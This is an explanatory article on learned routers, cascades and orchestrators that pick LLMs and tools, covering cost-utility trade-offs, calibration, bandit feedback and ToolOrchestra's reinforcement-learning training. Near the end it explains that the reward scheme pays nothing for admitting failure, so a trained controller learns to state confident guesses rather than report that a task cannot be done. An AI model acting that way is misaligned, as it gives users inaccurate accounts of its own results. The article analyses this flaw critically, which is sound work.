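# Learned controllers that choose tools and models in LLM systems: reliability, failure states and fallback

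## What is a learned controller in an LLM system?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that generates text in response to a request. Many systems now combine several LLMs with tools, such as a search service or a program that runs code, and some part of the system has to choose which model or tool to use next. A learned controller is a trained policy that makes this choice. The models and tools it can call are called components.

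Engineers also use "routing" for a process inside a single mixture-of-experts network, where a gate passes each token (a word or piece of a word) to some of the network's own layers. A learned controller chooses among separate models and tools. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, therefore treat it as a separate layer of the system from the models it selects.

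People usually use a learned controller to save money. In March 2023, an input token cost 150 times as much with OpenAI's GPT-4 as with GPT-J, a small open model, according to the price list in *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). Another reason is quality. GPT-4 was wrong and GPT-J was right on about 6% of a set of financial headlines, so even a buyer with no budget limit would sometimes have done better with GPT-J.

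An assistant might have three components: a small model that answers quickly and cheaply, a strong model that costs twenty times as much, and a code executor that writes a short program for the request, runs it and returns the output. A good controller would probably use the small model to name the capital of Australia, the code executor to add up all the prime numbers below ten thousand, and the strong model to judge whether a clause in a lease lets the landlord raise the rent mid-term.

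### The loop of choice and result

*LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the controller's work as a sequence of decisions. At each step, the controller's state consists of the request, optional information about the user, and the history of component responses so far. Based on this state, the controller either calls one component or stops. After a call, the system adds the component's response to the history, and the controller makes its next decision. When the controller stops, the system assembles the final answer from the responses it has collected. A system that always stops after one call is a special case of this process.

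The controller's action often contains more than the name of a tool or model. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to run this loop for up to 50 turns. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning, picks a tool, fills in its parameters and receives the output as new text. Such a controller can therefore pick the right tool or model but give it the wrong instructions.

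### Routers, cascades and orchestrators

Controllers differ in when they decide and in what they know at that moment.

| Controller | When it decides | What it can observe | The lease question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Once, before any answer exists | The request, and stored facts about the components | Goes straight to the strong model |
| Model cascade | After each answer | The request and the answers so far | Goes to the small model; a check rejects the answer; the strong model tries next |
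| Orchestrator | Before every step of the task | The request and every result so far | The small model extracts the dates, the executor computes the notice period, the strong model judges the clause |

*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) points out that a router's first choice is final, while a cascade has to run through its models in order without skipping any. A router also has to predict how well a model will do on a request before any model has tried it, whereas a cascade judges an answer that already exists. Prediction seems to be harder. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that most had similar accuracy. It suggests that an attempt at the task may reveal difficulties that the wording of the request does not.

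Some controllers combine routing and cascading. Dekoninck and colleagues propose "cascade routing", which can start with any model and move to any other until an answer is good enough. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) learns a policy of this kind that chooses at each step between stopping and calling any model not yet used. A production system may well put a router in front of a cascade.

### Origins in 2023

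The main designs appeared within a few months of one another. In *Toolformer* (February 2023), Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues trained GPT-J to decide when to call a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a question-answering system or a Wikipedia search. They had the model insert candidate calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept only those whose results made the words that followed easier to predict. They then trained the model further on the text with those calls included. In their tests, they allowed at most one call per input to prevent endless loops of tool calls, so the model could not use one result to choose the next tool.

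A month later, *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT as a controller without training it for the role. The system prompted ChatGPT to break a request into tasks, choose a model for each from written descriptions on the Hugging Face platform, and compose a reply from the results. The descriptions of all the relevant models would not fit into one prompt, so the system first shortlisted models of the right type by number of downloads.

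The *FrugalGPT* cascade followed in May. It sent questions about gold prices in news headlines to GPT-J first and accepted the answer if a small trained scorer rated it above 0.96. Otherwise it sent the question to a second cheap model, J1-L, with a threshold of 0.37, and used GPT-4 only if that answer also scored too low. This cost 80% less than sending everything to GPT-4, and accuracy was 1.5% higher. Earlier cascades handled prediction tasks with a fixed list of possible labels. By 2025, routers had reached consumer products, including OpenAI's GPT-5.

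### Rules, prompts and training

A controller can be hand-written rather than learned. For example, an engineer could write a rule that sends any request containing a digit to the code executor. This rule would wrongly send "What happened in 1914?" to the executor and miss "add up all the primes below ten thousand".

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured this weakness on 26 tasks, each with one correct route out of four: call a tool, run code, split the task up, or reason without tools. In 16 tasks the surface flags agreed with what the task required, and hand-written rules got all 16 right. In the other 10 the flags were missing or misleading, and the rules got none right, which is worse than always taking the same route (20%). Claude Sonnet 4.6, given only a prompt to choose a route, got all 26 right. However, a simple text matcher that compared each task description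 with a prototype for each route got 24, so most of the gain came from reading the description and little of it required an LLM. The team wrote the 10 tasks with missing or misleading flags to defeat flag-matching, so the rules' score of zero is a worst case and doesn't show how often such rules fail in practice.

Prompting can score 26 out of 26 on matching tasks to routes, but that test did not measure what each route costs, which is one reason to train a controller. When Su and colleagues gave prompted models a set of tools that included other models at various prices, GPT-5 passed most of the work to GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, relied heavily on GPT-5 regardless of cost. Newer models may not behave this way, but training still gives a controller feedback on whether its delegation was worthwhile, which prompting does not. Su and colleagues trained a controller by reinforcement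 learning, with rewards for correct answers and penalties for cost and delay. It scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, against 35.1% for GPT-5 alone, and was 2.5 times as efficient.

Training a controller requires records of which components succeed on which requests, and some routers need retraining whenever a new model joins the pool. HuggingGPT, by contrast, could use a new model once someone had written a description of it.

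### Weighing success against cost

Write p_i(x) for the chance that component i handles request x correctly, and c_i for the cost of calling it, in money or in waiting time. The utility of choosing component i is then

p_i(x) − λc_i

where λ is the price put on cost: how much chance of success the operator would give up to save one unit. With λ = 0, only success counts. The following table applies the formula to the assistant, with invented probabilities, costs in US cents and λ = 0.05, so that one cent is worth five percentage points of success. Each cell gives p_i(x) and then the utility.

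| Request | Small model (0.1¢) | Strong model (2¢) | Code executor (0.3¢) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | 0.95 → 0.945 | 0.98 → 0.88 | 0.05 → 0.035 |
| Sum of primes | 0.10 → 0.095 | 0.60 → 0.50 | 0.98 → 0.965 |
| Lease clause | 0.55 → 0.545 | 0.85 → 0.75 | 0.02 → 0.005 |

Sending the question about Australia's capital to the strong model is misrouting, even though that model is the most likely to answer correctly, because the small model is almost as reliable at a twentieth of the price. The best choice also depends on λ. At λ = 0.2, the lease question goes to the small model (0.53 against 0.45), even though that model's chance of answering correctly is only slightly better than even. The formula gives all errors the same weight, so an operator who considers a wrong answer about a lease worse than a wrong capital has to include that difference in the measure of success.

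Dekoninck and colleagues proved that picking the component with the highest estimated utility is optimal for a router with a fixed average budget, provided that λ is set to fit the budget. When two models tie, always taking the cheaper one may leave money unspent and always taking the more expensive one may exceed the budget, so the optimal router sometimes chooses between them at random, with weighted probabilities. For an orchestrator, the same trade-off applies to the whole task. Feng and colleagues subtract λ times the total cost of all calls from the quality of the final answer.

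### Calibration and the oracle

A controller has to estimate p_i(x). Because the utility formula weighs this estimate against a price, the estimate needs to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Raw confidence scores from LLMs are often poorly calibrated. *UCCI* (2026) corrects them for a model cascade by fitting a curve that converts confidence into a probability of error, which left an average calibration error of 0.03 on its workload. Calibration alone is not sufficient, though. A router that gave every request the small model's overall success rate would be well calibrated but could not identify which requests to send elsewhere.

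Routers and cascades also need to estimate different things: a router estimates the chance that a model solves a request, p_i(x), and a cascade estimates the chance that one particular answer is correct. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two because LLMs usually sample their words at random, so the same model can get the same request right on one try and wrong on the next. If the strong model solves a given problem 60% of the time, the router's ideal forecast is 0.6. The cascade's check can examine the answer, so its ideal output is 1 or 0. Grading the router's perfect forecast against single answers still gives an average squared error of 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²). Yang and colleagues prove that, in general, the error against single answers and the error against p_i(x) differ by exactly the variance in the model's correctness.

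The same randomness affects the usual benchmark for controllers, the oracle, a hypothetical controller that always makes the choice that proves best in hindsight. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the oracle as picking, for each request, the cheapest model that answered correctly. It also uses a lower baseline, the single model with the best average accuracy. The oracle's score reflects luck as well as knowledge. Suppose two models each solve a problem half the time, independently of each other. In hindsight, at least one of them is right in 75% of cases, but a router that knew both probabilities exactly would still succeed only 50% of the time. No router can therefore fully close the gap with the oracle.

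### One wrong answer, three possible faults

Two kinds of component failure matter to a controller. A loud failure produces a visible sign, such as an error message or a timeout. A silent failure returns a well-formed result that is wrong or incomplete. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, deliberately introduced both kinds into the tools of LLM agents. In the silent failures, the call succeeded but returned, for example, a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one item missing. The agents detected these much less often than the loud failures.

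Suppose the assistant confidently gives the wrong sum of the primes below ten thousand, with no error message. Three different failures would look like this to the user. The controller may have chosen the wrong component by sending the request to the small model, which produced a number without calculating it. The controller may instead have correctly chosen the code executor, but the program counted 1 as a prime and returned 5,736,397 instead of 5,736,396. Or the executor may have returned the correct sum, and the model that wrote the reply replaced it with a different number.

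Misuse of a good result is common in at least one setting. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined open-source models that solve mathematics problems with a code executor. In one case the executor returned the correct answer, 17, but the model relied on its own reasoning and answered 18. Such cases made up at least 15% of the errors in every combination of four models and four datasets. Good results can also be lost when several models combine their answers. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four LLMs proposed answers to graduate-level science questions and voted on them. At least one of the four was right on 95.5% of the questions, but the group's final answer was right on only 87.4%.

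How often each fault occurs depends on the system and on how the investigator classifies faults. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced failures in four kinds of multi-agent system, including research assistants and coding agents, and attributed only 32.4% of them to the components that carried out the work. They attributed most of the failures to the orchestrator, but its share included bad planning as well as bad choices of component. Wrong inputs are hard to classify. A taxonomy of tool errors that *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reviews puts them in a separate category, alongside wrong tool choice, execution errors and misread outputs. When a controller calls the right component with a made-up parameter, the fault is better attributed to the controller, because the component may work as designed and replacing it would not help.

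The remedies differ as well: retraining the controller for misrouting, repairing or backing up the component for a component failure, and changing how the system uses results for a misused result. An operator who keeps each component's raw output can find a failed component by checking that output, and a misused result by comparing it with the final reply. Misrouting is harder to establish because it depends on what another component would have done. A live system's log contains only the answer of the component that ran, so someone has to run the request on the others too. Moslem and Kelleher note that most routers train on complete records of this kind, with every candidate model tried on every request, and that these records are expensive to collect and to keep current as new models appear.

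## How does a router learn which model should answer a request?

A developer trains a router by running the candidate models on sample requests, recording how each model did, and fitting a predictor to the records. The predictor estimates p_i(x), the chance that model i will handle request x correctly. For each new request, the router picks the model with the highest p_i(x) − λc_i.

### From records to a choice

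Researchers mostly take their requests from public benchmarks, because the known answers make grading easy. They record the results in a table with a row for each request and a column for each model. Each cell shows whether the model answered correctly and how much the call cost. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) filled such a table in *IRT-Router* by running 20 models on every request in 12 datasets.

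The cost data matters as much as the quality scores. Song and colleagues gave each model a fixed cost based on its list price for output, which is simple but can mislead. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) measured what eight models cost per request. Qwen-3.5-9B had the lowest list price but cost more than GPT-5-nano because it used more tokens.

The marks are also noisy. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 models twice on the same 294 questions, with settings meant to make the output repeatable, and 5.37% of the marks changed between the runs. Running each model several times would give a better estimate of p_i(x) but would multiply the cost.

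For most predictors, the developer first uses an embedding model to turn each request into a list of several hundred numbers. Requests with similar meanings get similar lists. The developer then fits the predictor on one part of the table and tests it on another.

Suppose a small model costs 1 unit per call, a strong model costs 10, and the finished predictor gives the following estimates for two requests.

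| Request | Model | p_i(x) | Utility at λ = 0.01 | Utility at λ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 0.92 | **0.91** | 0.918 |
| A | Strong | 0.95 | 0.85 | **0.93** |
| B | Small | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.398 |
| B | Strong | 0.85 | **0.75** | **0.83** |

At λ = 0.01, A goes to the small model and B to the strong one. At λ = 0.002, A moves to the strong model as well, and the operator pays nine extra units for a gain of 0.03 in the chance of success. In general, the strong model is worth its price when

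p_strong(x) − p_small(x) > λ(c_strong − c_small)

so A switches at λ = 0.03/9, or about 0.0033, and B at λ = 0.45/9 = 0.05. Above 0.05, both requests go to the small model.

An error in the estimates matters only if it reverses this comparison. At λ = 0.01, the router would have to overstate the strong model's advantage on A by more than 0.06 to choose wrongly. At λ = 0.002, understating it by slightly more than 0.012 is enough. Margins this narrow make routers unstable. Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *OrcaRouter* that their router changed its choice of model for 16.7% of requests when the requests were merely reworded. They then added a rule that, if the top two models scored within 0.02 of each other, the router would choose the one with the better average in training. This reduced the changes to 2.4% of requests but lowered the benchmark score by about 0.86 points out of 100.

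### Four kinds of predictor

A **nearest-neighbour** router needs almost no training. It embeds the new request, finds the k most similar requests in the table, and uses each model's success rate on them as its estimate of p_i(x). If the small model solved four of the ten nearest neighbours of B, the estimate is 0.40. The router needs a graded table and an embedding model, and it has to search the whole table for each request. To add a model, the developer runs it on the stored requests and fills in a new column.

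To build a **text classifier**, the developer takes a small pretrained language model such as BERT, gives it one output per candidate model, and adjusts all its weights until the outputs match the marks in the table. The classifier can pick up on wording that a general-purpose embedding misses. But it has many more parameters to fit, so it tends to need more data, and it usually has to be retrained when the pool of models changes.

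**Matrix factorisation on human preferences.** Many requests, such as for help with a wedding speech, have no correct answer to grade against. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) instead used votes from Chatbot Arena, where users put a request to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. After cleaning, they had about 65,000 comparisons between 64 models, but very few for any particular pair. They therefore grouped the models into tiers by their scores on the site, and trained routers to predict whether a model from the top two tiers would beat one from the third.

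Matrix factorisation comes from recommender systems, which predict how a viewer will rate a film from a sparse table of ratings. The router learns a vector v_M for each model M and combines it with the embedding v_q of request q to give a quality score:

δ(M, q) = w · (v_M ⊙ (W v_q + b))

The router learns w, W, b and the model vectors during training. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The predicted chance that the strong model wins is σ(δ(strong, q) − δ(weak, q)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The router calls the strong model when this chance reaches a threshold that the operator sets.

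A model's chance of winning can separate the same requests as p_i(x), though the two are different quantities. If the two models' errors on A and B are independent, the strong model is right where the small one is wrong 7.6% of the time on A (0.95 × 0.08) and 51% of the time on B (0.85 × 0.60). Any threshold between these values sends A to the small model and B to the strong one. Actual votes also reflect tone and length, so they track correctness less closely than this calculation suggests.

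Ong and colleagues tested their routers on a choice between GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, a cheaper open model. On MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the matrix factorisation router had to send 25% of requests to GPT-4 to recover half of the quality gap between the two models. Random routing had to send 49%, and a BERT classifier trained on the same votes had to send 78%. The team then added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4 to the training data, at a cost of around $700, and these shares fell to 13% for matrix factorisation and 20% for BERT. On school mathematics problems, no router trained on votes alone beat random routing. The match between training data and requests seems to have mattered more than the type of predictor.

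**Item response theory.** Examiners use this theory to estimate people's ability from their answers to test questions. Song and colleagues treat each model as a person sitting the test and each request as a question. In its simplest form, the estimate is

p_i(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a_x θ_i − b_x)))

where θ_i is the model's ability, b_x is the request's difficulty, and a_x is its discrimination, meaning how sharply success depends on ability. Suppose the small model has ability 0 and the strong model 1. The probabilities in the example then correspond to a difficulty of −2.44 and a discrimination of 0.50 for A, and 0.41 and 2.14 for B. B is harder, and it also separates the two models about four times as sharply.

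If each model has a single ability score and all discriminations are positive, the model with the higher score is always more likely to succeed, so the formula cannot describe a small model that is better only at certain tasks, such as Hindi. Song and colleagues therefore give each model a vector of abilities. Their router computes these abilities from a written profile of the model, and computes difficulty and discrimination from the request's embedding. An operator can inspect these numbers to see why the router chose a particular model. In principle, the router could also handle a new model using only its profile.

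Nearest neighbours, the simplest of these methods, performs almost as well as the best. In *The Routing Plateau*, which compared 21 methods, it averaged 76.95% accuracy over five benchmarks, against 77.01% for the top method. Two versions of the item response router reached 73.6% and 72.4%. Retraining eight other routers with larger encoders, full fine-tuning and about 300,000 training requests instead of 23,000 added 1.24 percentage points on average. Nearest neighbours matched the eight routers' average when given the same extra data and the larger encoder. The routers had mostly learned which models are good overall. Requests that only a few models could solve accounted for between 53% and 81% of the gap to the oracle.

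### Learning from one answer per request

A complete table gives the router full information, but in use the router sees only the result of the model it chose. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because a gambler at a row of them sees only what the chosen machine pays out.

Treating such a log as a complete table leads to errors. Suppose a router at λ = 0.01 has handled many requests like A and B. It sent the A-type requests to the small model, which got 92% right, and the B-type requests to the strong model, which got 85% right. A developer who compared these averages would conclude that the small model is better, although the strong model is more likely to succeed on both types. Moslem and Kelleher describe a method by Tsiourvas and colleagues (2025) that learns from such logs, using causal inference to correct for how the system chose its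 models.

A bandit router avoids relying on old choices by experimenting. It has to balance exploration, which means trying models whose performance is uncertain, against exploitation, which means using the model that looks best so far. Bao and colleagues use a standard algorithm called LinUCB. For each model a, it fits a linear prediction of the reward from the request's features x and adds a bonus for uncertainty:

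score_a(x) = x·θ_a + α √(xᵀ A_a⁻¹ x)

The vector θ_a holds the fitted weights, and the matrix A_a accumulates the features of the requests that model a has handled. The bonus is large when the model has handled few requests like x, and it shrinks as the model handles more of them. The constant α sets how much the router explores. If the small model has a predicted reward of 0.80 and a bonus of 0.02, and the strong model has 0.78 and 0.10, the router sends the request to the strong model. It then observes the reward and updates θ_a and A_a for that model only.

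The reward in OrcaRouter is a quality score minus weighted penalties for cost, delay and failures such as malformed output. In a live system, the quality score can come from an automatic check, a second model acting as judge, or users' ratings. Moslem and Kelleher mention a system that treats a user resending the same request as a sign of dissatisfaction.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, trained a neural network that gives each model a probability of being called. During training, the router draws a model at random from these probabilities and observes its score and cost. The update makes that choice more likely for similar requests if the resulting reward is above the batch average, and less likely if it is below. An extra term in the objective favours spread-out probabilities so the router does not settle on one model too early. The network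 also receives the relative weights of quality and cost as an input, and training varies them at random, so an operator can change the trade-off later without retraining.

The router trained with partial information averaged 73.6% on five familiar tasks, compared with 70.9% for always using the largest model and 65.4% and 63.7% for two routers trained with full information. The full-information routers were probably just weak. Their lower scores aren't evidence that less information is better, because a full-information router could always ignore the extra results.

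The results for OrcaRouter suggest the opposite. With a pool of ten models, four bandit routers trained from scratch scored between 69.8 and 70.7 on RouterArena, a benchmark that combines accuracy and cost. Always calling DeepSeek-chat scored 70.3, so exploration gained almost nothing over a single good model. Routers fitted with full information scored 73.5 and 74.1. However, the team fitted those two on the benchmark's own requests and the bandit routers on other requests, so the difference in feedback explains only part of the gap. The version the team submitted started from complete records, then learned from bandit feedback, and scored 72.1. Starting this way seems sensible for most operators, since exploration sends some users to a model that the router expects to do worse.

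Theorists use regret to measure how much a router loses while it learns. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (Oliver, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines regret as the total shortfall in expected utility against a policy that knows the true averages. In the example at λ = 0.01, every B sent to the small model adds 0.36 to the regret and every A sent to the strong model adds 0.06. A router that always makes the best choice given the true probabilities has zero regret, even when it is unlucky, whereas a comparison with the oracle would count that bad luck against it.

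In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) give algorithms whose regret over T requests is at most about dT/√m with full information and dT√(K/m) with bandit feedback. Here d is the number of features that describe a request, K is the number of models and m is the feedback budget. With eight models, the second bound is 2.8 times as large as the first, and matching the first takes eight times the feedback budget. If m counts requests, full information requires grading all eight models' answers to each request, so both methods would need about the same total number of graded answers to reach the same bound.

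### Scoring a router

The easiest baseline to beat is random routing. If a router sends a random 40% of requests to the strong model, it recovers on average 40% of the difference in quality between the two models. Ong and colleagues measure a router's quality by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (router's quality − weak model's quality) / (strong model's quality − weak model's quality)

Always calling the strong model gives a PGR of 1 but saves nothing, so they vary the threshold and average the PGR over all shares of strong-model calls from 0% to 100%. Random routing averages about 0.5, and their best router averaged 0.80 on MT Bench. They also report how many strong-model calls a router needs to reach a given PGR, which gives the 25% and 49% figures above.

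A router can easily beat random routing and still be useless if it scores below the best single model, because the operator could call that model every time. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists average scores from LLMRouterBench, the benchmark of 33 models by Li and colleagues. Random choice scored 48.8, the best single model 68.0, the best router 71.9 and the oracle 91.6. RouterDC scored 61.3, which is 12.5 points above random choice but 6.7 below the best single model. It is one of the two full-information routers that the bandit router of Wei, Yang and colleagues outperformed. Li and colleagues found that several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

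A fixed lookup table that assigns one model to each type of task is another useful baseline. Lee's 294 questions covered seven types of task in three languages. The best single model missed 29 questions that another model got right, and assigning models by task type fixed 21 of those errors. The table Lee adopted answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33, compared with 245 for $7.69 with the best single model. Lee built and tested the table on the same questions, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Still, a learned router adds little if it cannot beat such a table. Small gains also need to be confirmed with repeated runs, because many marks changed when Lee ran the same models again.

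Many studies summarize a router's performance at all budgets as one number, the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of requests sent to the strong model. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, object that this number mixes the router's skill with the strong model's ability. Suppose, for example, that the small model is right on 50% of requests.

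- **A perfect judge with a modest partner.** This router always knows when the small model will fail, and it sends those requests first. The strong model solves 40% of them, as well as everything the small model can solve. Accuracy climbs from 50% to 70% by the time half the requests go to the strong model, and then stays there. The average over the curve is 65%.
- **A coin flip with an excellent partner.** This router chooses at random, but its strong model is right 90% of the time. Accuracy rises in a straight line from 50% to 90%, with an average of 70%.

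The coin flip scores higher. Dividing by the gap between the models, as Ong and colleagues do, corrects the ranking in this case (0.75 against 0.5 for the coin flip). Their measure still depends on the strong model, for example on how often it fails where the small model would have succeeded.

Wu and colleagues measure how well a router predicts the small model's failures. Their metric is the probability that the router gives a higher score to a request the small model fails than to one it solves. Guessing would give 50%. On familiar tasks, six existing methods averaged between 49% and 59%, while their own router, which uses the small model's internal activity before it starts to answer, averaged 69%. They report accuracy separately for tight, medium and generous budgets, because two routers with the same area under the curve can differ greatly at a particular operator's budget. Their metric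 omits the strong model's failures, which a router must also predict to learn when both models would fail and the cheaper one is the better choice.

### Switchcraft, a router for tool calls

Most routers learn from questions and answers. Switchcraft, from Agarwal and colleagues at Microsoft, routes requests that require a model to call a tool, for example to place an order for 150 shares. A paraphrase may be fine in a chat, but a tool call with "sell" instead of "buy" does the opposite of what the user wanted.

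The team collected 99,125 requests from five public benchmarks and ran eight models on each, which cost about $2,300. For most requests, a program compared the function name and arguments in each model's call with the correct ones, ignoring harmless differences such as the order of items in a set. The team then trained DistilBERT, a text classifier with 67 million parameters, to predict which of the eight models would get the call right. The classifier reads the latest user message, a shortened list of the available tools and as much of the earlier conversation as fits.

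In use, the router works as follows:

1. It converts the classifier's raw score for each model into a calibrated probability.
2. It estimates the chance that every model will fail. If this is too high, it calls none of them and hands the request back to the agent.
3. Otherwise it picks the cheapest model whose probability of success is above a threshold, using average measured costs. If no model qualifies, it picks the likeliest.

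With the team's tuned threshold of 0.90, request A would go to the small model, which scores 0.92. Neither model reaches the threshold on request B, so B would go to the strong model. The utility formula gives the same result at λ = 0.01. The threshold rule has no explicit weight for cost, so the team sets the thresholds to fit a budget.

The table gives results on 9,746 test requests. Accuracy counts a refusal to route as a wrong answer.

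| Method | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 66.9% | $2.95 |
| Item response router | 70.7% | $1.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6% | $11.33 |
| GPT-5.3-chat (best single model) | 75.6% | $6.62 |
| Nearest neighbours (k = 10) | 76.5% | $3.00 |
| Switchcraft | 78.3% | $2.75 |
| Oracle | 85.7% | $0.40 |

Switchcraft was 2.6 points more accurate than the best single model at 59% lower cost. It beat both that model and nearest neighbours in all 20 training runs, each with a different random split of the data, so the lead is unlikely to be noise. Without calibration, using raw scores and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the same classifier reached only 73.3% accuracy, less than GPT-5.3-chat alone.

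Agarwal and colleagues also report a "routing accuracy" of 86.4%, which gives credit for handing back requests that no model could solve. Switchcraft handed back 57% of these and 1% of the solvable ones. The credit is fair if the agent can do something useful with a returned request, such as asking the user for clarification. But the single models could not earn it, so 78.3% against 75.6% is the better comparison.

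Most of the remaining misrouting wasted money. Switchcraft chose a model that failed where another would have succeeded on 6.6% of requests, and on 52% it chose a model that succeeded when a cheaper one would have too. The typical overpayment was only about $0.16 per 1,000 requests, but a few long conversations were expensive. The router ranks models by average cost and cannot predict when a particular conversation will cost far more.

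On a sixth benchmark, held out of training, Switchcraft still matched or beat each individual model at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5.3-chat. But a nearest-neighbour method did equally well there, and Switchcraft caught only 2.8% of the unsolvable requests. The pool of models also becomes outdated quickly. In a further test, Switchcraft was 4.5 points more accurate than the newer GPT-6-Luna, but Luna cost 6.6 times less. Adding Luna to the pool would probably cut costs, but the team would have to retrain the router first.

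## How does an orchestrator learn to call tools and models over many steps?

Developers train a router like Switchcraft on a table that shows how every model did on every request. An orchestrator makes too many choices for such a table. With ten tools and eight calls per task, it could make 100 million different sequences of calls, before counting the different instructions each call could include. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning. The controller attempts whole tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. ToolOrchestra, which Su and colleagues published in November 2025, is one of the best-documented systems of this kind.

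### Tools and models in one list

The team started from Qwen3-8B. For each task, the controller receives the user's request and a list of tools in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. Each entry holds a tool's name, a description and the parameters it accepts. Search services, a Python executor and other language models all have the same kind of entry, so the controller calls GPT-5 in the same way as it calls a search engine. A simplified entry for a model might look like this:

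```
{
  "name": "ask_qwen3_32b",
  "description": "Strong at mathematics and biology. Unreliable on exact chemical names.",
  "parameters": {"question": "string"}
}
```

The description matters most when the controller is given a model it never used in training. To write a description, the team ran the model on ten training tasks and had another LLM summarise how it did. Ten tasks are a small sample, so the description can easily miss a weakness.

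The controller receives each result before it chooses its next call. Suppose a user asks how many days passed between two events described in different Wikipedia articles. The controller might search for each event in turn and then have the executor subtract the dates. If the second search found nothing useful, the controller could reword the query or call a model instead.

The training tasks came from a public set of reasoning questions and from about 4,000 synthetic tasks in ten domains, such as travel and medicine. An LLM generated the synthetic tasks, along with databases and functions for working on them. A program checked whether the controller left the database in the right state, changed the right entries and gave the user the required information. For each task, the team offered a random subset of the tools and varied their prices, so that the controller had to use the list it was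 given instead of always relying on the same tool.

### Scoring a whole attempt

For every attempt, the training program records whether it solved the task, how much it cost, how long it took and how often it called each tool. It rescales each measure to run from 0 to 1 across the attempts at the same task, so that the cheapest attempt gets 1 for cost and the most expensive gets 0. A measure on which all the attempts are equal counts as 0. The reward is

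R = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … if the attempt solved the task, and R = 0 otherwise

where the m's are the rescaled measures and the w's are weights between 0 and 1. The weights represent a user's preferences, which the controller sees in words. For example, a company employee with confidential files might ask for local models where possible.

The team used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The controller makes eight attempts, or rollouts, at the same task, and the program compares each reward with the others in the group:

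A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A is called the advantage. The update makes what the controller wrote in that attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Limiting the size of each change keeps training stable.

The following example uses groups of two, with a weight of 1 for solving the task, 0.5 for cost and 0 for everything else.

| Group | Attempt | Cost | Solved | Reward | Advantage |
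|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Calls GPT-5 | 30¢ | Yes | 1 | +1 |
| Hard task | Calls a small model | 5¢ | No | 0 | −1 |
| Easy task | Calls GPT-5 | 30¢ | Yes | 0 | −1 |
| Easy task | Calls a small model | 5¢ | Yes | 0.5 | +1 |

On the hard task, the cheap attempt gets no reward for its low cost because it failed. On the easy task, both attempts succeed, so their rewards differ only because of cost. The controller therefore becomes more likely to call GPT-5 on tasks like the first and less likely to call it on tasks like the second. It can learn when the expensive model is worth its price without anyone labelling tasks as hard or easy.

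An unsolved task earns zero reward, whether the controller admits it could not find the answer or confidently states a wrong one. Guessing is therefore a better policy than admitting failure, because even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a positive expected reward. The choice of training tasks probably makes this worse. The team removed synthetic tasks that LLMs failed to solve in eight tries, so the controller would rarely have seen a task for which "this cannot be done" was the right reply. Even if a component reports a clear failure state, the controller earns nothing for passing that report on to the user.

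### What the training added

Su and colleagues compared the trained controller with models they only prompted. In the table below, the basic tools are search, a code executor and functions such as looking up a flight. The full set also includes other LLMs. FRAMES is a set of factual questions that each require several Wikipedia articles, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The costs are averages over Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and FRAMES.

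| Controller | Tools | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 23.4 | 66.3 | – | 6.2¢ |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2¢ |
| GPT-5, prompted | Full set | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8¢ |
| Claude Opus 4.1, prompted | Full set | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5¢ |
| Qwen3-8B | Basic | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3¢ |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | Full set | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6¢ |
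| Qwen3-8B, trained | Full set | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2¢ |

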